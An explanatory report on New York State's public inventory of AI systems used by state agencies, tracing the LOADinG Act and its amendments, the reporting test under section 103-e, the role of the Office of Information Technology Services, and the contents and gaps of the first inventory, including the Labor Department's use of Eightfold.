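# New York State's Inventory of AI Used by Its Agencies and the Role of the Office of Information Technology Services

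## How the LOADinG Act came to require a public AI inventory

New York State's AI inventory is a public list of artificial intelligence systems that state agencies use in ways that directly affect the public. The state's Office of Information Technology Services (ITS), which runs technology for the agencies and sets their AI policy, compiles the list and must post it on New York's open data website every 30 December. ITS published the first edition on 30 December 2025, listing 19 systems at 13 agencies. This requirement is in section 103-e of the State Technology Law, in the same article that establishes ITS and sets out its powers, according to Justia's *2025 New York Laws* (2025).

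Governments keep AI inventories because the public cannot easily see which decisions are automated. Someone whose benefit claim is denied usually cannot tell from the letter whether a caseworker or software made the decision. In 2024 a spokesperson for State Senator Kristen Gonzalez said that New York agencies already used automated systems to issue driver's licences, award public benefits, process applications for low-income housing and review taxes, as Quinlan reported in *New York automation bill would limit state agency use of AI*. The federal government also keeps an inventory, in which agencies disclosed roughly 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to *New York's LOADinG Act*, a history of the state law by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank.

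The New York inventory grew out of a bill that did not contain one.

### The act of 2024

Gonzalez introduced the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act, in June 2023, and Steven Otis sponsored it in the Assembly. It covered "automated decision-making systems", defined broadly as software that uses algorithms, computational models or AI techniques to automate, support or replace human decisions, but excluded spreadsheets, spellcheckers and similar tools. The final version, the New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2023), required "continued and operational meaningful human review" whenever a state agency used such a system to deliver public assistance or for anything that materially affected people's rights, liberties, safety or welfare. The reviewers had to understand the system's risks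 and limits, be trained to use it, and have the authority to overturn its output. The same condition applied to buying a system.

An agency also had to carry out an impact assessment before using a system, then another at least every two years and before any material change. The assessment had to describe the system's aims, algorithms and training data, and cover tests for accuracy, discrimination, security and foreseeable misuse. An agency that found biased results had to stop using the system and any information it had produced. The agency had to send each assessment to the governor and the legislative leaders at least thirty days before the system went live, and also had to publish it on its website. Agencies could redact passages on grounds such as privacy or security if they explained how they had made that decision. For systems already running, each agency had to send the legislature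 a single report naming the vendors and describing the human judgement that the software supported or replaced.

The public would therefore have learned about these systems from assessments scattered across agency websites, and no office was responsible for gathering them into one list.

The bill had no employment provisions until an amendment of 3 June 2024, according to the Manhattan Institute, and Plural Policy's *S 7543* shows that both houses passed the bill three days later. The amendment barred any use of an automated system that caused state employees to lose positions, hours, wages or benefits. It also barred agencies from transferring employees' current duties, or "future duties and functions ordinarily performed by employees", to such a system.

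Unions welcomed the act, mostly for these clauses. The president of the Public Employees Federation (PEF), one of the state's largest public-sector unions, hoped it would bring transparency and called it "a rational and thoughtful approach to managing the state workforce" (PEF, 2024). The Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA), another large union, praised its "groundbreaking employee protection language", as quoted by the Empire Center, an Albany think tank that criticized the act as an early Christmas present for the unions. The Empire Center noted that the state's office and clerical workforce fell from about 43,400 in 1988 to about 14,700 in 2023, in large part because of new technology, and argued that a rule against transferring duties to machines would have impeded this decline. The figures show how such a rule could raise the state's costs, but they have little bearing on the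 act's separate human-review and assessment duties, which would have allowed agencies to automate under supervision.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, with conditions, on 21 December 2024 as chapter 674 of that year's laws. In a statement reproduced by PEF (2025), she wrote that "changes were necessary" to clarify the disclosures about employment tools and AI systems and to protect workers' rights under existing collective bargaining agreements. In that passage she did not mention the human-review and testing duties, which were soon removed.

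### The chapter amendment of February 2025

A New York governor who wants changes to a passed bill can sign it in exchange for the legislature's promise to amend it in the new year, through a follow-up law called a chapter amendment. WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence as Gov. Hochul signs stack* (2025) describes Hochul spending the last weeks of 2025 negotiating such changes as a condition of her signature. By the Manhattan Institute's count, she has amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, roughly twice her predecessor's rate. The negotiations are private, so the public record consists mainly of the original law and its amendment.

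For a few weeks the LOADinG Act was hard to report because a new version was about to replace the law on the books, so accurate news stories could differ. On 26 December 2024, Bloomberg Government's *NY Worker AI Protections to Sunset in 2028 Under Hochul Changes* (2024) described the coming version, a last-minute deal under which the job protections would expire in July 2028 and agencies would not have to test systems for harm to civil liberties. A day later, the Associated Press' *New York state government to monitor its use of AI* (2024) described the existing law, under which agencies would have to assess their software and post the results online.

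Two identical bills, S822 and A433, made the replacement. Hochul signed them on 14 February 2025, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*, and they became chapter 96 of the laws of 2025. The New York State Senate's *A. 433* shows the deleted words in brackets and the new ones in capitals.

| | Act as signed, December 2024 (chapter 674) | After the chapter amendment, February 2025 (chapter 96) |
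|---|---|---|
| Human review | A condition of using or buying systems that affect benefits, rights, safety or welfare | Removed |
| Impact assessments | Before use and at least every two years; published; agencies must stop using biased systems | Removed |
| Disclosure of systems in use | One report from each agency to the legislature | Yearly public lists |
| Central AI inventory | None | Kept by ITS, posted every 30 December (section 103-e) |
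| Employment tools | No separate rule | Each agency lists its own on its website every 30 December (section 402) |
| Job protections | State Technology Law; existing and future duties; no expiry | Civil Service Law, section 80(10); existing duties only; expire 1 July 2028 |
| Main duties take effect | 21 December 2025 | 1 July 2025 |

The amendment and the act it amended both took effect on 1 July 2025, so no agency ever had to comply with the human-review or assessment duties. Readers who look up the law can still be misled by, for instance, Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 403*, which reproduces the old assessment requirement at length. New York State United Teachers (NYSUT), the teachers' union, made a more serious error. NYSUT (2025) told legislators in a June memo that the February amendment had made AI systems subject to continued human review, although the amendment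 had removed that requirement.

The record only partly explains why the legislature agreed to the exchange. Gonzalez's own memorandum for chapter 96, as the Manhattan Institute summarises it, cited streamlining the transparency provisions and concerns that parts of the 2024 law were unnecessarily burdensome. The public can now consult one list for the whole of state government, rather than documents that would have been spread across dozens of websites. But an impact assessment would have included the results of tests for bias, while section 103-e requires only that an inventory entry give the system's purpose and uses, and ITS decides what else to collect.

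### Two lists, and a shared definition

Chapter 96 created two disclosure duties that are easy to confuse. Under the first, agencies send entries for a central inventory to ITS, which publishes them together and gives a copy to the governor and legislative leaders. Under the official text, the New York State Senate's *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory* (2025), the inventory covers AI systems that may "directly impact the public", and ITS may withhold some details, for example on security grounds.

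The second duty falls on each agency and does not involve ITS. The New York State Senate's *Disclosure of automated employment decision-making tools used by state agencies* (2026) requires an agency that uses such a tool to list it on its own website, with a description, the date use began and a summary of its purpose. The requirement covers tools that "materially automate or replace" human decisions about matters such as hiring, pay, discipline, promotion and dismissal. The 2024 act also covered software that only supports a decision. Because the current definition omits that wording, an agency could argue that it need not list a program that ranks job applicants for a manager to choose from.

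A recruitment system that is influential enough may belong on both lists, because Section 103-e includes decisions about individuals in "hiring and employment" among the activities that affect the public. Someone who wants to know how the state uses AI on its own workforce therefore has to check both the central inventory and each agency's website.

Chapter 96 also tied the inventory to the job protections by using the same definition of an AI system for both. The Civil Service Law now forbids agencies to use "artificial intelligence systems as defined by" section 103-e to displace employees or transfer their existing duties. This gives agencies a reason not to report a system to ITS, since reporting it comes close to conceding that the labour rules apply. The Manhattan Institute predicts that caution will instead lead agencies to treat most software near casework as covered, because a wrong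 guess could bring a union grievance, but its search of published court and labour-board decisions found no dispute under the statute so far.

### A second inventory, enacted and repealed

Gonzalez and Otis tried again within months. Their new bill, S7599-C in the Senate and A8295-D in the Assembly, passed the Senate 59 to 0 and the Assembly 143 to 2 in June 2025, according to LegiScan's *NY S07599* (2025). Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY S07599* (2025), and it became chapter 711.

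The bill, which the New York State Senate printed as *An Act to amend the state technology law, the education law* (2025), would have restored much of what chapter 96 had removed and applied it more widely. A new Article 5 of the State Technology Law would have covered every government agency in the state, down to villages, school districts and fire districts. Each agency would have had to list its automated decision-making tools on its website, assess their impact every two years using the old tests for bias, and stop using any tool that failed those tests. The bill restored the human review requirement only in part. Article 5 referred to tools "permitted" with meaningful human review under section 502, but section 502 was now a disclosure rule and contained no such condition. The drafters seem to have carried the phrase over from the 2024 act without the clause that imposed the condition.

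The important part for ITS was a second inventory, in a new section 103-f. It would have listed state agencies' automated decision-making tools, meaning software that automates, supports or replaces human decisions, except for basic office programs and the employment tools already on agencies' own lists. The second inventory was broader than the one in section 103-e because it did not require that a tool directly affect the public and had no general exclusion for fixed if-then rules. A simple eligibility calculator that stays off the AI inventory might well have appeared on the second one.

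Section 103-f took effect at once, although it relied on a definition in Article 5, which was not due to start until a year after signing. Read literally, the section required ITS to post the second inventory on 30 December 2025, eleven days after Hochul signed the bill, using entries that agencies should have submitted by the end of October.

The bill also added the job protections to the Education Law, covering school districts, community colleges, and the state (SUNY) and New York City (CUNY) public university systems. Unions stressed these protections. CSEA's *This Year in Albany 2025* (2025) backed the bill mainly as protection against layoffs and cuts in hours, with transparency as an added benefit. Walker (2026) reported in PEF's magazine that the union's president accepted that AI was unavoidable and wanted members protected if the state was going to embrace it. NYSUT made the broadest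 case, arguing that people should have the final say on decisions that could alter the lives of those they serve, and that agencies often used AI without the knowledge of the people affected.

At the time of signing, a law-firm summary, JD Supra's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*, mentioned no chapter amendment. Within three weeks, on 8 January 2026, Gonzalez introduced one as S8831, and on 21 January the Assembly substituted it for its companion bill, A9487, according to FastDemocracy's *A 9487* (2026). Hochul signed S8831 on 13 February 2026 as chapter 86, according to BillTrack50's *NY S08831* (2026). The deal may have been settled well before then, since a January flyer, CSEA's *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), already described job protections for county, city, town and village employees. The December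 law had not named these employees, and S8831 added them.

S8831 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the state technology law, the education law*, 2026) begins by repealing Article 5, along with the requirements for the second inventory and a one-off report to the legislature on tools already in use. In place of Article 5's duties, local governments, school districts and public universities need only list their employment tools on their websites "to the extent feasible".

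This result is hard to see on the state's own website. The New York State Senate's *Automated Decision-making In Government Agencies* (2026) still sets out Article 5, and its *Automated decision-making tool inventory* (2026) still gives the second inventory in full, each with a note that it lapses on 1 July 2028. Section 17 of S8831 gives the whole December law that expiry date, and the notes appear most likely because whoever updated the site applied the date to every section, including those that S8831 had already repealed. The repeals are explicit, and under section 18 they take effect on the same date and in the same manner as the December law, so Article 5 was never in force before its repeal. The Manhattan Institute reads the law the same way.

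### The duties now in force

| Duty | Who must comply | Provision | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI inventory, every 30 December | ITS, with entries from state agencies | State Technology Law, section 103-e | No date set |
| Web list of employment tools, every 30 December | Each state agency | State Technology Law, section 402 | No date set |
| Web list of employment tools, "to the extent feasible" | Local governments, school districts, SUNY, CUNY, community colleges | State Technology Law, section 402-a | 1 July 2028 |
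| No displacement of employees or transfer of existing duties through AI systems | State agencies and the local and educational employers above | Civil Service Law, section 80(10), and Education Law | 1 July 2028 |

The local lists are new. The New York State Senate's *Disclosure of automated employment decision-making tools used by covered entities* (2026) sets their first deadline as the 30 December after enactment, the same day the second AI inventory is due. The page for section 402 also gives a 2028 date, but that date applies only to the wording of its heading.

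The Manhattan Institute concludes from this history that an accountability law turned into a job-protection law, and that the accountability requirements "have since been repealed". Its description of the shift is largely fair. The legislature twice enacted impact assessments and withdrew them before they applied to anyone, while the ban on displacing workers, which first covered only state agencies, was extended to nearly every public employer in New York. But the claim of repeal goes too far, because the AI inventory is itself an accountability measure. The legislature added it to the 2024 act during the first round of cuts and left it unchanged in the second. The inventory may also outlast the protections that the unions fought for, which end on 1 July 2028 unless the legislature renews them. ITS will still have to publish an inventory that December.

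## What agencies must report and how ITS collects it

State agencies do not have to tell ITS about all the AI they use. Under section 103-e, as the New York State Senate publishes it, a system belongs in the inventory only if it meets four conditions:

- It is machine-based and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set.
- Its use may "directly impact the public".
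- It does more than basic calculation, basic automation or following fixed if-then rules.
- A state agency uses it.

Agencies apply these conditions to their own software, so the length of the inventory depends heavily on how they read them.

### The reporting test

Most software that people would call AI makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in the statute's sense. The definition describes a system that takes in data, builds a model by automated analysis and uses the model to produce "options for information or action". Its examples include machine learning, large language models, natural language processing, computer vision and generative AI. The inclusion of generative AI makes clear that chatbots are covered, even though a program that drafts text does not obviously recommend or decide anything.

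Impact on the public is harder to judge. A system has such an impact if its use would control, materially affect or "meaningfully influence" the outcome of activities that bear on the public's safety, welfare or rights. An agency therefore has to judge both the system's effect on an activity's outcome and the activity's effect on the public. The statute's examples include assessing individuals in policing, housing, hiring, finance, education and health care; making decisions about benefits and child welfare; and running emergency services and critical infrastructure. Other activities can also count.

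The word "directly" is misleading in this test, because software that the public never sees can qualify if it shapes a caseworker's decision. A website chatbot that only gives an agency's opening hours probably does not qualify, even though the public uses it directly, because its answers have little effect on anyone's safety, welfare or rights. The threshold for influence also looks low. Software does not have to make the decision to qualify, and the statute does not define "meaningfully influence", the weakest of its three alternatives.

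A state agency that pays benefits might use an eligibility calculator, a model that ranks possible fraud cases, and a chatbot that drafts memos.

The calculator compares an applicant's income and household size with limits in the regulations to determine whether the person is eligible and for how much. It clearly affects the public, since access to benefits is one of the statute's own examples. But the agency need not report it, because a programmer wrote every rule in advance and the calculator builds no model from data. This is true even though a mistyped income limit could wrongly turn away thousands of people. The agency would have to report the system if it added a component, trained on past applications, that estimated whether applicants had understated their income. A program with hundreds of interlocking rules is harder to classify. It is hardly "basic", but the exclusion for if-then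 systems does not use that word. But that exclusion does describe systems that "automatically initiate predetermined actions", and a program that only advises a caseworker arguably initiates none.

The fraud model was trained on closed cases to identify features that tend to go with fraud. It scores every open case, and investigators start with the highest scores. The model makes predictions from learned patterns, so only its impact on the public is open to argument. If investigators have time for only 200 of 5,000 cases, the score largely determines whom they investigate, even if, as the agency might argue, they reach their own conclusions and the score does not affect what they find. The people they investigate may have to produce documents or may lose their benefits. The score is also itself an assessment of an individual. For both reasons, the agency should report the model.

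The chatbot runs on a large language model, so it is plainly AI. If employees use it only to draft memos about office moves and training days, the agency can leave it out, because those memos have no real bearing on the public's safety, welfare or rights. But the test applies to the use, so the agency may have to report other uses of the same chatbot. For example, if a caseworker has it summarise a family's file before deciding on their benefits, the summary may meaningfully influence the decision, and the agency would have to report that use. An agency that gives a general-purpose chatbot to thousands of employees has to know how they use it, because the contract alone does not show whether it must report them.

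### Langevin's argument about routine uses

Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, quotes Clara Langevin, who manages AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group. Langevin argues that many internal uses are hard to classify. An agency may see software that ranks grant or permit applications, flags cases for investigation or helps to triage child welfare cases as routine office work. But these uses "could reasonably be considered to affect the public", and without more guidance or examples, agencies could classify them differently. Two agencies might then run the same software and only one report it, and a reader of the inventory could not tell whether the other had no such system or had read the test more narrowly.

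Some of her examples are more ambiguous than others. The statute mentions decisions about child welfare, so an agency that left out a triage tool would have to make the weak argument that sorting cases by urgency does not meaningfully influence what happens to the children. Grants and permits are less clear, because the statute mentions neither, the applicant is often a business or another organisation, and a ranking may change only how long the applicant waits. A note published with the first inventory adds to the uncertainty by excluding "back-office or purely internal AI tools", a category that does not appear in section 103-e. A grant-ranking model could fall under that exclusion because only staff see it, even though it may help determine who gets the money.

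Langevin wants New York to adopt a clearer definition of reportable use, specific procedures, and guidance for each sector. She contrasts the state's approach with the federal inventory, for which agencies must determine whether a system could harm people's civil rights, privacy, health or safety. Federal agencies also review their systems in several stages to identify higher-impact uses. Because the federal questions also require judgement, the review may do more than their wording to keep the answers consistent.

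### Who counts as a state agency

Section 103-e is in Article 1 of the State Technology Law. That article's *Definitions*, in section 101, cover any "department, board, bureau, commission, division, office, council, committee or officer of the state", but not the legislature or the courts. They do not mention public authorities, the semi-independent corporations that run much of New York's infrastructure.

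The omission of public authorities is probably deliberate, because the legislature named them in two other definitions. Section 401 of the N.Y. State Technology Law, *Definitions*, which applies to the lists of employment tools that agencies post on their own websites, has almost the same wording but adds "public authority". Section 501, part of the Article 5 that the legislature repealed before it took effect, also named public authorities and public benefit corporations.

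The best-known body affected is the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs New York City's subways and buses. The N.Y. Public Authorities Law's *Metropolitan transportation authority* section establishes it as a public benefit corporation. On the most natural reading, the MTA would not have to report to ITS a camera system that picked out suspected fare evaders, but it would have to list on its own website any software that materially automated its hiring. The labour rules also apply more widely than the inventory. In the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026), the ban on transferring existing duties to AI covers employees of the state "or any agency or public authority thereof". The job protections could therefore apply to the camera system even if it did not appear in the inventory.

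ITS has not confirmed this reading. According to Zou, it has not clarified whether bodies such as the MTA must report. Its spokesperson, Scott Reif, did not specify which agencies must take part.

Zou writes that the reporting duty applies to some local governments that work closely with state agencies, such as county social services departments, and that it should cover agencies' contractors. Section 103-e mentions neither local governments nor contractors. The likely basis for including them is the ITS policy on AI. Its first edition covered local governments, vendors and contractors when they used technology for which a state body was responsible. That wording would cover a county working in a state system but might not cover one that bought and ran its own software. Onondaga County did not take part in the first round but told Zou that it planned to join the second.

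### The yearly cycle

| When | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| No date set | Issue guidance on what information each entry must contain | ITS |
| By 31 October, 60 days before publication | Submit entries | State agencies |
| At any time | Demand further information from an agency | ITS |
| Before publication | Decide what to withhold | ITS |
| 30 December | Post the inventory on the state's open data website | ITS |
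| No date set | Send copies to the governor and legislative leaders | ITS |

Agencies began reporting their systems to ITS in March 2025, Zou found, months before the legal requirement in section 103-e took effect that July. They reported under the AI policy, which had provided for an inventory since January 2024. The policy's first edition required ITS to publish the inventory only "to the extent practicable" and gave agencies 180 days after guidance was issued to submit their systems.

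Agencies had to submit their entries for the second inventory by 31 October 2026. A system that an agency began using the next day could go unreported until the following round, and the public might not learn of it until 30 December 2027, almost fourteen months later.

ITS has considerable control over what agencies report. It could ask for vendors' names or accuracy test results, in addition to a system's purpose and uses, without new legislation. Reif told Zou that ITS had recently given agencies more documentation and training to improve their reporting, but offered no details.

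ITS can also check what agencies report, because it "may ask and shall receive" from any state agency the information it needs for the inventory. It could, for instance, send an agency a list of its software contracts and ask which products use AI. But section 103-e does not require ITS to verify entries, and it sets no penalty for agencies that report late or omit something. In practice the process relies on self-reporting, and ITS said it had not independently validated the entries when it published the first inventory. ITS does sometimes decide whether software counts as AI. A spokesperson for the Division of Criminal Justice Services told Zou that ITS had determined that the division used no products that met the state's definition.

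### What ITS may withhold

Section 103-e lets ITS keep "certain information" out of the published inventory if ITS determines that disclosure would jeopardise the security of information technology assets. For example, if an entry named the software that guards a state network, an attacker could look up its known flaws. ITS can also leave out information covered by the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Law (article six of the Public Officers Law), which protect such things as personal privacy, trade secrets and some law-enforcement records.

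ITS decides what to withhold, although Zou reports that its reporting guidelines let agencies ask it to withhold a tool for privacy or safety reasons. "Certain information" could mean a detail within an entry, such as a vendor's name, or the whole entry. Readers can't tell when a whole entry is missing, as they can with a blank field. Section 103-e does not require ITS to publish how many entries it has withheld or why. The 2024 act would have required agencies to explain how they decided on redactions in their impact assessments.

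Dru Rai, the state's chief information officer and head of ITS, told legislators at a budget hearing that he was not sure whether the first inventory was short because submissions had been withheld under this power. The legislative leaders might be able to find out from their own copies, if those are complete. The statute calls for "a copy of the artificial intelligence inventory" and does not specify whether that means the full version or the published one.

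### The AI policy and its revisions

Section 103-e requires disclosure but does not regulate how agencies use AI. ITS regulates that use through its policy NYS-P24-001, first issued in January 2024, eleven months before Hochul signed the LOADinG Act. The first edition, the NYS Office of Information Technology Services' *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), contains most of the definition that later went into the statute. The policy covered systems that "control or meaningfully influence" activities affecting safety or rights, and the legislature widened this test slightly by adding material impact and the public's welfare. Under the policy, agencies were also to judge a system's impact "in consultation with ITS", a step the statute omits.

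The first edition required an agency's leaders, including its legal executives and ethics officer, to approve a new AI system before the agency adopted it. The agency had to assess the system's security, privacy, legal and reputational risks, and tell members of the public when they were dealing with AI. Staff had to make the final decision on anything that affected the public, and "automated final decision systems" were "not permitted." The ITS policy therefore already had a human-review rule when the legislature removed a similar requirement from the LOADinG Act in February 2025. The policy gave the public weaker protection than a statute would have, because ITS can amend its policies at any time and agencies can ask it for exceptions.

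ITS revised the policy in March 2025 in response to an audit by the State Comptroller, and again in June 2026. According to Zou, the June revision removed a provision under which certain agencies, including the Labor Department, would have assessed the risks of their AI systems jointly with ITS. The 2024 version had no such provision, so ITS probably added it in March 2025. Agencies now carry out the assessments largely on their own.

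Rai had already described the division of responsibility in much the same way at the budget hearing on 12 February 2026 (Rai, 2026, *Testimony of Dru Rai*). When Senator Gonzalez asked how ITS was managing the risks of a hiring platform at the Labor Department, Rai replied, "We are there to help, but they are responsible for taking the risk."

The June revision also narrowed who must report to the inventory, from "state entities" to "state agencies". In the 2024 edition, "state entities" included the agencies defined in section 101 and the bodies listed in an order that Governor George Pataki issued in 2002. That order, *Executive order no. 117* in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, covers the state and city universities and every public benefit corporation whose head the governor appoints. The governor appoints the MTA's chairperson, with the Senate's consent, so the old wording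 arguably required the MTA to report. But the MTA's duty was unclear, because the same edition listed "authorities" among the bodies that were only encouraged to follow the policy. If "state agencies" now has its section 101 meaning, the MTA is probably exempt from reporting under the policy as well as the statute.

ITS did not answer Zou's request for comment on the changes. The new wording may simply bring the policy into line with section 103-e. The end of joint risk assessments could affect the inventory's accuracy more, because ITS staff who helped assess a system would know it existed and could notice if the agency failed to report it.

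## What the first inventory disclosed

The first inventory is a short table on New York's open data website, titled "NYS AI Systems Inventory: Beginning September 2025". According to the federal catalogue's record of *NYS AI Systems Inventory* (2025), the table's five fields are the agency, the vendor, the product, its main AI capability, and a description of its purpose and use.

ITS chose most of these fields itself, since section 103-e requires only the last. Because ITS added the vendor and the product, readers can look a system up elsewhere, such as in contract records or court filings. The table has no fields for a system's risk level, its test results, the date the agency began using it, the number of people it affects, or whether an employee reviews its output. An agency could include this information in its description, but readers could not compare systems on these points unless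 every agency did so.

The catalogue lists the dataset as issued on 17 September 2025 and last changed on 30 December 2025, the day ITS published the entries. The month in the title therefore probably reflects when ITS set up the dataset, not when agencies began using AI. The word "Beginning" suggests that ITS will add later rounds to the same dataset. Unless it also adds a date column, readers will need a saved copy of the first edition to tell which systems are new in December 2026.

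### The totals and the two caveats

Zou found that the table lists 19 systems at 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies, an average of about 1.5 for each agency that reported any.

ITS published the list with two caveats. The first is that the list leaves out tools that agencies use only internally. In written testimony to legislators in February 2026, Rai called it the "first-ever inventory of AI tools in use by state agencies", which makes it sound broader than it is. The same testimony described a pilot in which nearly 1,000 state workers took an AI course and tried a tool called AI Pro. A tool like that stays off the list as long as employees use it only for internal work.

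ITS also did not independently validate the entries, so each row is an agency's own account of its software. An entry is still good evidence that the agency uses the product, since agencies have little reason to report software they do not have. It is weaker evidence of what the product does there, because an agency may describe the product's intended purpose or repeat the vendor's description.

### Eight of the systems

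Zou names eight of the 19 systems, at seven agencies. The table below starts with the systems that come closest to making decisions about people.

| System | Agency | People affected | Connection to a decision about a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eightfold, a job-matching platform | Department of Labor | Job seekers | Ranks candidates for employers, who decide whom to hire |
| Document verification | Department of Motor Vehicles | People who submit documents | May affect whether the department accepts a document |
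| Distracted-driving detection | Office for People With Developmental Disabilities | Drivers, their passengers and other road users | Flags the behaviour of an individual driver |
| Dataminr, a threat monitor | Homeland Security and Emergency Services | People at or near the events it detects | Alerts officials, who decide how to respond |
| Form translation | Department of Motor Vehicles | People who need forms in another language | None directly, but errors can affect an application |
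| Google Translate, for forms | Department of State | People who need forms in another language | None directly, but errors can affect an application |
| AI narration of instructional materials | Higher Education Services Corporation | People who use the materials | None apparent |
| Companion robots | Office for the Aging | Older people who are lonely | None apparent |

Document verification comes second because a mistake could immediately affect a particular applicant. If the software marked a genuine document as suspect, its owner might have to wait longer or find other papers. The harm would depend largely on whether an employee looks at the document before the department rejects it.

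The driving software also singles out individuals, but its consequences depend on how the office uses the results. The software might only sound a warning in the vehicle, which could prevent a crash, but if supervisors received a record of each incident, it could also affect a driver's job. Zou reports that a privacy case over this software was settled for $4.25 million in 2025. The settlement does not establish that anyone broke the law, but it shows that monitoring drivers can lead to privacy claims.

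Officials use Dataminr to learn of threats, so it is less directly involved in decisions about named people. An alert can still seriously affect people if it leads officials to send police to a gathering, and critics have objected to the product's use in surveillance of protesters.

Translation is usually routine, but an error could change the outcome of an application even though the software makes no decision. For example, if a translated licence form garbled a question about seizures, an applicant might answer it wrongly, and an employee might then refuse the application without knowing that the translation was at fault.

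It is harder to see why the Higher Education Services Corporation, the state's student aid agency, had to report AI narration. A synthetic voice that reads a script has little influence on anyone's safety, welfare or rights. The corporation may have reported it out of caution, which would mean that at least one agency read the reporting test broadly. According to Zou, the narration is also part of a class action alleging voice theft, where the grievance belongs to people whose voices the software allegedly copied rather than to the students who listen to it.

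The last entry in the table is for companion robots, which the Office for the Aging uses to combat loneliness. They may affect people more deeply than anything else listed, since an older person may talk to one at home every day. That person may care more about what the robot records and who can hear it than about whether it makes decisions, but the inventory has no field for the data a system collects.

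### Eightfold at the Labor Department

The Labor Department uses Eightfold's software to run its Virtual Career Center, a free website for job seekers and employers. The system matches the skills, experience and interests in a job seeker's profile with openings, according to SUNY Empire's *New York State Department of Labor Digital Employment Resources* (2026), which draws on the department's own material. HRD's *New York State boosts AI-powered virtual career center* reported that Eightfold adapted the platform so the department could open it to more employers, and the state's 500,000 businesses can now use it.

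Employers also use the matching, to find candidates. The New York State Department of Labor's *Virtual Career Center for Business User Guide* (2023) describes this "AI Matching" along with tools for scheduling and for moving candidates through the stages of hiring. According to Greater Rochester Chamber's *Hire Using AI* (2023), an employer registers, posts a job and receives a list of candidates ranked by how well they meet the business's needs. On its employer page, the New York Virtual Career Center invites businesses to "click-to-offer" from such a list.

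The department told Zou that Eightfold serves to "augment the job matching the Department has always done". This is partly true, since an employment officer who picks five people to send to an employer also decides who gets a chance. But mistakes vary from officer to officer, whereas a single ranking method can repeat the same mistake for every employer on the platform. SUNY Empire's main argument for the technology is that military job titles often mean little to civilian employers, so software that looks at the underlying skills could bring veterans to their attention. If the software misread those skills, however, it could rank the same veterans near the bottom for many employers.

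The inventory does not give the system's start date or number of users. The employer page carries a 2020 copyright notice, so the system had probably been running for about five years when ITS listed it. Eightfold's *Using cutting-edge technology to help employers fill key roles* claims that more than 800,000 job seekers have signed up, but this is the vendor's figure and readers cannot check it against the inventory.

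### The lawsuit against Eightfold

Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI in a California court on 20 January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reported. They rely mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law that regulates credit bureaus and background-check companies. Companies the act covers must let people see and correct the reports employers use to judge them.

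Kistler and Bhaumik allege in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* that Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success" and that employers often discard those with low scores before anyone reads their applications. They also allege that the company gathers social media profiles, location data and records of internet activity, and that applicants cannot see or dispute the result. According to the National Law Review, they would only have to show that Eightfold compiled consumer reports without following the required procedures, not that the scores are biased or even wrong. Wilful violations carry damages of $100 to $1,000 each.

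The case therefore depends on whether Eightfold is a "consumer reporting agency", a business that assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it is not such an agency because it makes software that employers use to analyse, for their own internal use, information that applicants have provided, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

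This defence is strongest if the software uses only what applicants and employers put into it. Kistler and Bhaumik quote Eightfold's marketing, which names LinkedIn and GitHub among the public sources its platform analyses. The company has replied that it does "not scrape social media and the like", quoted in Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*. Both statements could be true if, for example, Eightfold gets such data by other means, or uses it to train its model without adding it to individual applicants' profiles. The case had moved to federal court and was still at the pleading stage in late April, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), so no court had yet tested either side's account.

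The suit mainly concerns Eightfold's reports to employers such as Microsoft and PayPal, and both plaintiffs, Kistler and Bhaumik, live in California. New Yorkers who create a profile in the Virtual Career Center at least know that the platform exists, while the plaintiffs say many applicants elsewhere do not. But those New Yorkers have the same interest in knowing whether outside data affects their ranking and how to correct a mistake.

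### Who answers for the risk

The Labor Department told Zou that it had completed a risk assessment to ensure that Eightfold complied with the state's AI policy. It did not say whether it had taken further precautions because of the lawsuit, or whether ITS had given it any direction. Because the legislature dropped the requirement to publish impact assessments, the public has only the inventory entry and the department's statement that it completed one.

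Senator Gonzalez raised the Eightfold hiring platform with Rai at the February budget hearing, about three weeks after the lawsuit began. Rai answered that the department was responsible for taking the risk, which is consistent with the rule that an agency's own leaders approve its AI systems. But if the provision for joint risk assessments was still in force in February, ITS shared responsibility for assessing the risk, even if the department alone decided to accept it.

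### Agencies' own lists of hiring tools

Eightfold might also belong on the Labor Department's web list of automated employment decision-making tools, which was due the same day as the inventory. That list must give each tool's start date, according to the New York State Senate, but does not have to name the vendor. A reader would need both the inventory and the list to learn who made a hiring system and how long the state had used it.

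The definition in Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 401* covers decisions "regarding employment", including "selection for recruitment", and does not expressly limit them to an agency's own staff. A platform that ranks candidates for private employers could therefore qualify. The department could argue that the software only supports a decision, since employers choose whom to contact, but that argument would be weaker if employers rarely looked beyond the first few names.

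Web searches found no such list from any agency. Search engines may have missed a list, and an agency that uses no such tools does not have to post anything, so this does not prove that agencies broke the law. Section 402 makes no office responsible for collecting the lists, so someone who finds nothing on an agency's website has to ask the agency whether it uses no such tools or has failed to disclose them.

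## How complete the first inventory is

A system can be missing from the AI inventory because the law does not cover it, because ITS lawfully withheld it, or because an agency should have reported it and did not. Only the last is a failure to comply with section 103-e. The published table does not show why a system is missing, so testing the claim that the inventory is incomplete requires outside evidence about each system. An inventory that fully complies with the law could still leave out much of the AI that matters to New Yorkers.

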